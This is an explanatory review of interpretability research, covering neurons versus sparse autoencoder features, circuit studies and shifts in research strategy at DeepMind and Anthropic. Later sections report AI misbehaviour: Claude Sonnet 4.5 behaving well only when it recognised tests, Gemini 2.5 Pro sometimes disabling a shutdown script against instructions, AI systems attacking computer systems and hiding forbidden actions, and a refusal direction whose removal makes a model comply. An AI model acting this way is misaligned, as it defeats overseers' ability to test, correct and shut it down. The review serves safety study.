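Cammarata has also reinterpreted the famous examples. If the dog neurons had been storing the car, some later neuron should have read the car back out of that combination, and he says none does. He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another with the right structure. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*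 (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. This should be easy to check, because a V shape alone should also activate the neuron.

Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

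This explanation is easy to over-apply, because almost any two things are related somehow. Cats and cars both have V shapes, but cats' eyes also resemble headlights, and both turn up in driveways. A judge who expects to find a connection will usually find one. The training history gives some protection, because recursive generalisation predicts that intermediate steps like "diy" will appear in order, whereas arbitrary packing doesn't. It would also help to have the judge look for connections between meanings taken at random from different neurons, without knowing which meanings came from the same neuron.

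Cammarata thinks some of the old observations were right. When he retrains the original architecture, the deep layers are still messy, although he says even the least legible neurons grow into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones. So the field had noticed a real problem with an early network and then assumed it applied to networks in general.

### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons in language models came from an unfair comparison. A transformer's neurons sit in its MLPs, the blocks that follow attention in each layer. An MLP computes an activation hᵢ for each neuron, multiplies it by a fixed vector wᵢ, and adds up the results:

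m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

Earlier studies of circuits often compared SAE features with the entries of the output m instead of the neuron activations h. Each active neuron adds a vector with thousands of entries to m, so a single neuron can change nearly all of m. A computation that used one neuron would therefore have appeared to use thousands of units.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using h in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should continue with "does", not "do", even though "managers" is closer to the verb. The benchmark came from earlier work on SAE circuits, with 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

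To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If s is the strength of that preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(s with only the circuit − s with nothing) / (s with the whole model − s with nothing)

For example, if the preference is 5 in the whole model, 1 with every unit at its average and 4.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then fall to about 1.

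Switching from m to h made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still did slightly better until Arora and colleagues changed how they chose the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by averaging over many steps between two inputs, and can be noisy. They instead used RelP, which replaces the network's curved operations with straight-line approximations for the given input. RelP also avoids counting products twice. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, multiplying each input by its gradient gives each input credit for 6, or 12 in total. RelP halves the credit, so each gets 3 and the total is 6.

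With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. RelP only slightly improved the circuits built from SAE features on MLP outputs. The comparison favored SAEs in one respect, because a circuit could include the SAE's whole error term as a single unit.

This shows that one grammatical contrast can be explained with as few neurons as SAE features, but even a small set of neurons may be hard to understand. A second experiment gives limited evidence that neurons can be understood. Arora and colleagues repeated Anthropic's study of the state capital question using neurons, and found small groups that represented steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the answer. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers did not need to train a transcoder.

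The figure of 200 could be too low, because fixing everything else at its average is a milder test than searching for the most damaging combination. Braun and colleagues' small circuit for "her" failed the harder test. But the SAE circuits were tested the same mild way, so this doesn't affect the comparison much. Wu and Arora were not neutral, since they had also helped create AxBench, where SAEs did poorly, though here they built on a benchmark and code from researchers who favoured SAEs.

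### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Researchers had usually named neurons by collecting the texts that activate them. When Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's computation, the neurons appeared much tidier.

The two approaches can disagree because of how a neuron works. Write x for the vector that enters the MLP. In most current language models, a neuron's activation is

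a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are fixed vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The part with g acts as a gate, which mostly keeps the neuron quiet when g · x is well below zero. The neuron then adds aw to the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and add to. The vector x depends on everything the earlier layers have done, so very different texts can activate the same neuron. But what the neuron adds always lies along w. It can add more or less of w, or subtract it, and nothing else.

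Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is a good example of polysemanticity, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. That description comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which published descriptions for every neuron in the model.

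To read an output vector, Shone and Dunlap used a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced that July to find concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, gives a plain account of the calculation. Researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the response over many texts. This gives a matrix J. If U is the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for every token, the tokens that a neuron promotes are those with high scores in

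UJw

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons were related to the fact.

The results are this tidy partly because the question was what a neuron adds, and a neuron has only one output vector, so it can't add different things in different contexts except by changing sign. Each vector could still have promoted a jumble of unrelated words, but most didn't. A neuron that adds one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would still pass this test, because it never does both at once. A technique that looks for concepts the model can put into words may also miss neurons that do other work,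 such as tracking sentence structure.

Which view of a neuron is correct depends on the purpose. If you want the model to say "John", it doesn't matter which texts normally activate the neuron. Those texts do matter for detecting when someone is asking about password cracking, because a neuron that also responds to the Gospels is a poor detector.

The practical results fit this distinction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used no extra training and chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that most activate them and the words they promote. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

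Neurons also make it easier to see what changes when developers train a model further. A second SAE will often learn different features from the first, but neuron 2760 in layer 28 stays in the same place after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also used this comparison to test methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods seemed to hide knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it, so a developer who took the model's wrong answers as evidence could believe the knowledge was gone.

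### Audits of larger models

Cammarata's best-known estimate is that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, do mainly one thing, often with minor related uses. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. He puts the share of poles that do two related things at around 7%, and he can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look somewhat cleaner. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has two clean poles, though many people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

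Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It depends partly on how many weak activations the researcher considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job or several is a matter of taste. One of his tools also assigned this neuron "unrelated jobs" because its analysis was based only on the preceding text and didn't account for the neuron often predicting the word "boat". He added an overall number because early readers wanted one, and says nobody should rely on it too much.

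The 1.7% reported in 2023 and the 90% reported in 2026 measure different things. The models, the tools, the standard for success and even the unit being counted all changed. The new figure also doesn't show that Bricken and colleagues misjudged their neurons, which may really have been hard to interpret in such a small model. Running the 2026 methods on that model would show how much of the change comes from better tools and how much from better networks.

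More formal evidence came in November from Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested three ways neurons could have failed as units. Neurons might have no identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of things for a short description to cover, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

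When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each input, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range. They then traced which earlier parts of the network drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and sorted its activity into "modes" with different roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were still polysemantic.

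AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones a model guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that fits only old examples.

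A judge that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks out when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether it fires or not. In a million passages, the judge would pick out 950 correctly and about 50,000 incorrectly, so fewer than 2% of its choices would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison, and distinguishing passages about the *Titanic* from passages about other shipwrecks would be harder.

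### Larger models and harder texts

The result on weak activations came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for dense models, which have no router.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
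|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rises because larger models have many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. Including those neurons raises the share of active neurons their model kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

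In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the router explained much of the neurons' apparent neatness. The router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the expert's neurons respond to a narrow range of tokens partly because they never receive the others. The post doesn't include a test on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on the token.

These numbers are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, because preserving nearly everything a model predicts is much harder than preserving its choice between "does" and "do". But they limit how useful readable neurons can be. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear label, nobody could read them all to find out why a model chose one word. Researchers would still have to work out which neurons mattered and how they interacted.

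The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that safety researchers care most about surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An average rise of 2.9% in loss could hide a much larger failure on any of these. Interpretability had this problem before with the BERT neuron, whose apparently clear meaning disappeared when researchers changed the dataset.

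Well-known researchers were also unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda thought it was interesting but not a big update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it isn't yet clear how much combinations of neurons matter. These objections mostly concern how much follows from giving up the original reading of the car circuit, and none of them is a defense of that reading.

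### Where superposition might remain

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

The residual stream must compress much more. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so 458,752 neurons add their vectors to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another. Many neurons may write nearly the same vector, which would reduce the overlap between different meanings, but some overlap is hard to avoid.

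Overlap also causes noise, because a layer that reads one feature picks up a little of the others. If features overlapped in the neurons as well, the errors would be worse at every step, and Linsefors doubts that correcting them would be worthwhile. Parameter decomposition also provides some evidence against overlap in the neurons. It found fewer active parts in the MLPs than neurons, whereas a network that used superposition to fit extra computations into its neurons should have more. But that evidence comes from a small four-layer model.

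If Linsefors is right, *Toy Models of Superposition* described something real, but the field was wrong to assume that it explained polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues' toy network compressed its features into fewer dimensions and then recovered them, which is more like the residual stream than an MLP. Linsefors also thinks superposition isn't a very useful concept in practice, so this is only a partial defence of the paper.

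### A slow correction

People who think interpretability lacks foundations can make a strong argument from this episode. The car circuit was a single example, yet it helped to justify years of work. InceptionV1 is a small network whose weights anyone could inspect, so researchers could have looked in 2020 for later neurons that read the car back out. Comparing SAE features with h instead of m didn't require new technology either. Researchers knew that polysemantic neurons could have other causes, and Bricken and colleagues gave one in the paper that popularised SAEs. But researchers put far more effort into improving SAEs than into checking whether they were needed.

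The case for healthy exploration rests on how the correction happened. Cammarata overturned a result he had helped discover, which is unusual. Some of the work wasn't possible in 2020, because nobody had AI agents that could experiment on thousands of neurons. Work on neurons also never stopped completely. Choi and colleagues released their descriptions during the SAE boom, and Shone and Dunlap used them two years later.

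Researchers who returned to neurons also kept tools from earlier work, even though they changed the basic unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark and code from research on SAE circuits, and checked RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where it was the best method of its kind. The new studies test their claims by switching neurons off or changing them, a practice that spread while neurons were out of favour.

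The original mistake looks more like a failure to check foundations than a reasonable bet that went wrong, because some of the checks required little work. The correction is more encouraging but unfinished. Goodfire sells interpretability products and has an interest in networks being readable, and the 90% figure comes from an informal audit by people who expected neurons to be clean. Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic got results that point the same way, but they measured different things. The most useful next study would have outsiders rate neurons and SAE features from the same modern model without knowing which were which, as Jermyn did for a one-layer model in 2023. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

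### Which work depended on the old premise

If the new view of neurons holds up, SAEs trained on MLP activations would lose most of their original purpose, because the neurons would need little untangling. Attempts to design networks with cleaner neurons, such as Anthropic's 2022 activation function, would also seem less urgent. Researchers would have less need for transcoders, because they could trace many computations through the real neurons and avoid the risk that a replacement works differently from the original. SAE features could still help researchers explore a dataset or spot wrong labels, but there would be less reason to treat them as the network's own units.

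Much other interpretability work would still be useful if individual MLP neurons were readable. Researchers often apply SAEs, probes and steering vectors to the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own and may be where superposition actually occurs. Readable MLP neurons would also leave questions about attention heads unanswered. Parameter decomposition would have less to explain in the MLPs, but it also covers the attention weights. Natural language autoencoders describe a whole vector of activations at once, so the case for using them doesn't depend on single neurons being unreadable.

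## What research teams kept, dropped and concluded

Researchers used probes, steering vectors, direct interventions on activations and a mathematical description of the transformer throughout the rise and fall of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These four tools never depended on whether neurons or learned features were the right basic unit. If the field has any validated primitives, they are probably among these four.

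### Four tools that stayed in use

Researchers can validate a probe as a detector by testing it on new examples, which is standard practice for classifiers across machine learning. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended probes as monitors for AI systems that need little compute. But a good score doesn't show that a probe measures what a network represents. Sentiment probes, for example, did about as well on random versions of BERT as on the trained model.

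Steering vectors are easier to test, because anyone can see whether the model's behaviour changed. For example, DeepMind's researchers had claimed that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make a model comply, and it does. Steering is convenient, but prompting easily beat simple steering vectors in AxBench. A vector that works well on average can also fail on many individual inputs, and it sometimes captures an accidental property of the examples used to make it, so researchers have to check its effects each time.

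Interventions on activations come closer to being a primitive. The researcher changes a number inside the network, and whether the output then changes doesn't depend on any theory of features. The result is harder to interpret, partly because networks often repair themselves. Suppose a component adds 3 to the model's score for an answer. If removing it makes later components add an extra 2, the score falls by only 1, and the component looks a third as important as it was. The result also depends on whether researchers replace the activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Researchers agree on the operation but not on how to infer a component's importance from the result.

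The 2021 mathematical framework for transformers has the strongest claim, because much of it is algebra. Write xⱼ for the vector at position j in the text. Ignoring some scaling, an attention head at position i scores each earlier position by

xᵢᵀQᵀKxⱼ

and converts the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then adds to position i the sum over j of

AᵢⱼOVxⱼ

Here Q, K, V and O are matrices of trained weights. The product QᵀK determines where the head attends, and OV determines what it copies from there. Doubling every number in V and halving every number in O would not change what the network does, so anyone interpreting V alone may be studying an arbitrary choice. In the framework, the products are the objects to study, and no later discovery about features can overturn that.

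Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a mistake in the framework's account of one-layer models. The framework also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that affects how confident a model is in its predictions. Most current models rotate the outputs of Q and K according to position, so the first product now varies with the distance between two tokens. These problems are fixable, and later work on circuits has relied on the framework without having to prove it again, though it doesn't explain what the matrices mean.

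Researchers are also starting to build on some newer tools. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons' outputs. Other researchers improved the lens by changing how they traced effects back through the network. In October, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, which adopts that improvement. The original lens averages over text positions, some of which are very noisy, so the J++ lens sorts the positions into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the old lens. Its developers ran the comparisons themselves and presented them as preliminary. Even so, three groups built on one tool within four months, as one would expect if work in the field were accumulating.

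### Why people choose their tools

A tool can stay in use because it is sound or because it is easy to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The respondents were a broader group than the people who study circuits, and most used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. They could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 mentioned popularity, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it.

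Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or assumed they were. Yet 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who like explanations may have been more likely to answer, and note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the true share who don't know how to check quality could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 61%.

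Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. By its count, 77% proposed a new method, 11% gave a formal definition of their goal, and 11% included a study with users.

They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, an error rate of 12%. With that error rate on every question, the model would report formal definitions in 12% of papers even if none had any, so the reported 11% is consistent with a true share of zero. The same correction would raise the share of papers proposing new methods to about 86%. The model was probably more accurate on some questions than others, but its errors don't obviously weaken the complaint.

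The lack of a matching figure for areas with sound foundations weakens it more, because new methods are a good way to get a paper accepted in most of machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through methods that nobody could justify in theory. They reply that deep learning had measurable success to guide it, whereas explainability has no clear signal of progress. That is a good reply for methods that promise to help users, which are their main target. They exempt research that aims only to understand how networks work, but that research also needs some signal of progress.

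### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known practical success of 2025 used one of the oldest and simplest tools. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers and users would not want. The measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the new model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved perfectly when it recognised one.

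A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic removed part of this effect with a steering vector. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about DeepMind's new strategy, describes the method. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt telling it that it was in a test and on another telling it that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests:

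v = a(test) − a(real user)

h′ = h − αv

Here h denotes the model's activations, and α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the vector raised the measured rate of misalignment to about 8%.

The 8% rate doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the subtraction was only a partial fix and Google DeepMind considers current alignment tests highly contrived. Subtracting the vector could also have caused some of the misbehaviour, if the vector contained something related to good conduct as well as to tests. DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doesn't think it happened here. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size can't rule it out, because that only tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

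SAEs did not beat the simple vector. This failure is notable because one hope for SAEs was that they would find cleaner directions for concepts. DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer a model away from something as abstract as awareness that it is being tested.

DeepMind's account covers only one case, is second-hand and supports a strategy the team was promoting, although Lindsey gave feedback on a draft. But it is a fairly clear example of an old operation solving a new problem while years of work on a newer method added nothing. The problem was new because earlier models had not recognised tests well enough to spoil them.

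### DeepMind's strategy of December 2025

DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on SAEs after the probing experiments of early 2025, and in December it also gave up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now starts from a problem whose solution would help make much more capable AI safe, such as how to stop models from acting differently when people test them. Because those more capable models don't exist yet, the team chooses a proxy task, such as suppressing a current model's awareness of tests, and measures progress on that.

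The team blames the lack of such tasks for its slow progress on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. It says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, it learned hardly anything about whether SAEs could give a readable account of a network, and that it learned much more once it tried to use them. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that steering vectors and probes are better when researchers already know which concept they want.

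Proxy tasks can be broader than narrow benchmarks. One example the team admires is an auditing game in which human researchers, not AI agents, looked for a model's hidden goal. A proxy task can also be a prediction. Someone who claims to know why a model is deceptive should be able to name a small prompt change that will stop the deception.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, and gives an example from its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer when it received a warning that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they stopped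 there without examining its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

For research that begins from curiosity, the team aims to check for any sign of success after two weeks. By then the researchers should have looked for a proxy task that confirms what they found. They can extend the period once, but otherwise they should move on.

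DeepMind's team accepts that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every lie that a model plans more carefully. The team's advice on curiosity-driven work has another weakness, because it lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have their result. Suppose a worthless finding has a 10% chance of passing any given task. If researchers try it on ten independent tasks, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one. To guard against this, they would need to report the tasks it failed or confirm the finding on a task chosen by someone else.

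### Basic discoveries and the two-week check

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries. Ngo argued that these often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good, so a retreat from basic science there would be a particular loss.

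Google DeepMind's team answers a similar objection in an appendix and concedes that the objection might be right. The team describes the choice as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and its members disagree about it. They say that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven work. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher would usually achieve more by being practical. A commenter who replied to Ngo went further and argued that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

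A team that drops ideas quickly can miss most of the good ones it tries and still find more than a patient team, because it tries many more ideas. Suppose one research idea in 20 is good. A good idea has the same chance each week of showing its first sign of success, which takes eight weeks on average, while a bad idea never shows one. At 50 working weeks a year, a team that drops every idea after two weeks without a sign will find about 28 good ideas in 100 researcher-years. A team that gives each idea 26 weeks will find about 10.

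If no good idea shows any sign of promise in its first three weeks, the impatient team finds nothing, while the patient one does almost as well as before. Ngo in effect claims that the most valuable ideas take longer than that to show promise. DeepMind's team allows more time for inherently slow work, such as designing new network architectures, but someone has to recognise such work in advance.

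DeepMind's favourite example, the audit of Sonnet 4.5, fits the two-week rule less neatly than DeepMind implies, because Lindsey's team relies less on proxy tasks than DeepMind recommends. According to DeepMind, the team usually takes an interesting behaviour and experiments freely until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's researchers consider this team unusually good at exploratory work and don't expect most people to succeed the same way, and they may be right.

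Another complaint, made in the Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, is that interpretability requires extra resources and then has to compete with methods that never look inside the model. Work survives if it outperforms those methods, whether or not it explains anything. The shutdown experiment, for example, found a convincing cause of the behaviour without adding to anyone's knowledge of how the network works. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether Gemini is dangerous, but it matters more to a field that hopes to have better tools ready when reading a model's written reasoning stops working.

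### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, that possibility was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on December 3 that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into readable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still studies how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

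Lindsey gives several reasons, most of them about the models. Developers currently catch much bad behaviour by reading what models write, including their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability is a natural way to study that.

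The shift was also partly due to how well the methods worked. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Natural language autoencoders, one tool for such translation, had already helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audit Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey cautions that they aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence. An unreliable monitor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose a monitor reading a model's outputs misses 10% of bad actions, and one reading its activations misses 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 6%. The improvement disappears if the activation monitor fails on exactly the cases where the model hides its intentions best. Adding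 the second monitor also produces more false alarms, which people have to investigate.

Using a tool in production doesn't show that it describes the network accurately. A monitor has to raise the alarm at the right time, which it could do even if the explanation behind it were partly false. The investigations need a more accurate explanation, because an engineer who believes a false one may fix the wrong thing.

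### A defence of the ambitious programme

Goodfire's Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. If he is right that most neurons are readable, the disappointing results from SAEs show little about whether people can understand networks, because researchers were studying a second model instead of the network itself. He proposes a period of rapid normal science, in which AI agents run more experiments on neurons and circuits than people could manage.

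Readable neurons would remove some of the obstacles that DeepMind's team gave as reasons for pessimism. Superposition and the persistent errors that SAEs leave when they reconstruct activations both matter much less to someone who works with the neurons directly. But the team also listed self-repair and the complexity of agents that take many steps and use outside tools, and readable neurons don't solve either problem.

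Cammarata says that his retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He reports similar results on language models with up to trillions of parameters, though in less detail. DeepMind's researchers have learned to distrust a feeling of understanding, and their remedy would work here. Cammarata could publish predictions of how the classifier will respond to unusual images or to changes in particular weights, and let other people test them.

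The ambitious programme still has supporters. *Reverse engineering*, an unsigned overview of the area, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's interest is evidence of demand, but it also gives Goodfire another reason to be optimistic in public. Google DeepMind's team wants people to judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks, but never called for it to stop, and says it would be delighted if a complicated method won.

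### Improvements that came from interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which Potts posted in August 2025, there is a list of cases where studying networks led to better ones:

- In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to find a design that set a new record on ImageNet.
- Researchers discovered induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.
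- Causal abstraction, the theory behind tests that swap a network's internal values between inputs, improved steering.
- Work on image transformers led to register tokens, which are extra blank positions in the input that the network can use as working space.

Potts adds that studying how transformers represent position helped researchers replace an early scheme that could not have handled today's very long texts.

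Potts doesn't mention that none of these examples required settling the dispute over neurons and learned features. They came from looking at attention, activations, or how an input affects the output. Like the tools that survived the turnover, they suggest that a field can produce useful results while its most ambitious theory keeps changing.

The list is less helpful for judging how productive the field has been. Potts chose successes and didn't count the analyses that led nowhere. Nobody knows how soon engineers would have found the same improvements by trial and error. Potts also defines interpretability broadly, to include informal study of how models behave and learn. By that definition, almost any successful change to a network comes partly from interpretability.

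Potts is much less positive about safety, and could not name one success in that area. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the cause informally, and fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody examined its circuits or activations. The audit of Sonnet 4.5, which came out the following month, is a reasonable first candidate for a safety success. The faulty training data that natural language autoencoders helped to find in 2026 is probably a better one.

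### Failed methods and new needs

The teams changed direction for different combinations of reasons. The table separates results that counted against a method from changes in the models or in what people needed.

| Decision | Evidence against the old approach | New models, tools or needs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind cuts back on SAEs, early 2025 | SAE probes lost to ordinary ones, and SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge | Little role |
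| DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering as its main goal, December 2025 | Slow progress, SAE errors, self-repair | Models that recognise tests or resist shutdown |
| Some researchers return to neurons, 2026 | A new reading of the evidence for superposition | Better tools, and AI agents to run experiments |
| Anthropic changes its priorities, December 2026 | A complete account proved difficult | Less written reasoning, and real incidents to investigate |

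Only the first of these is close to a pure case of a method failing its tests. In the two laboratories' later decisions, slow progress and the new incidents are hard to separate as causes because each made the other matter more. If Anthropic had been near a complete account of its models, the incidents would have been a reason to finish it, and without the incidents, slow progress might have justified more patience. A team that drops a slow method during an emergency hasn't shown that the method was wrong, and someone with more time could reasonably continue with it.

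The teams' own explanations also deserve some skepticism, because people tend to remember their reasons as more orderly than they were. Google DeepMind's researchers say the strongest argument for their new approach is now that it seems to work, rather than any of the developments that led them to it. They deny changing course to prove themselves useful to Google. Their denial may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and employees may not notice all the pressures on them.

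Two leading laboratories reached similar conclusions within a year, but only partly independently. DeepMind's post used Lindsey's audit as its main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft. A year later, Lindsey announced Anthropic's change. DeepMind's team also names Potts among the people who influenced its thinking. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had not been reading and advising one another.
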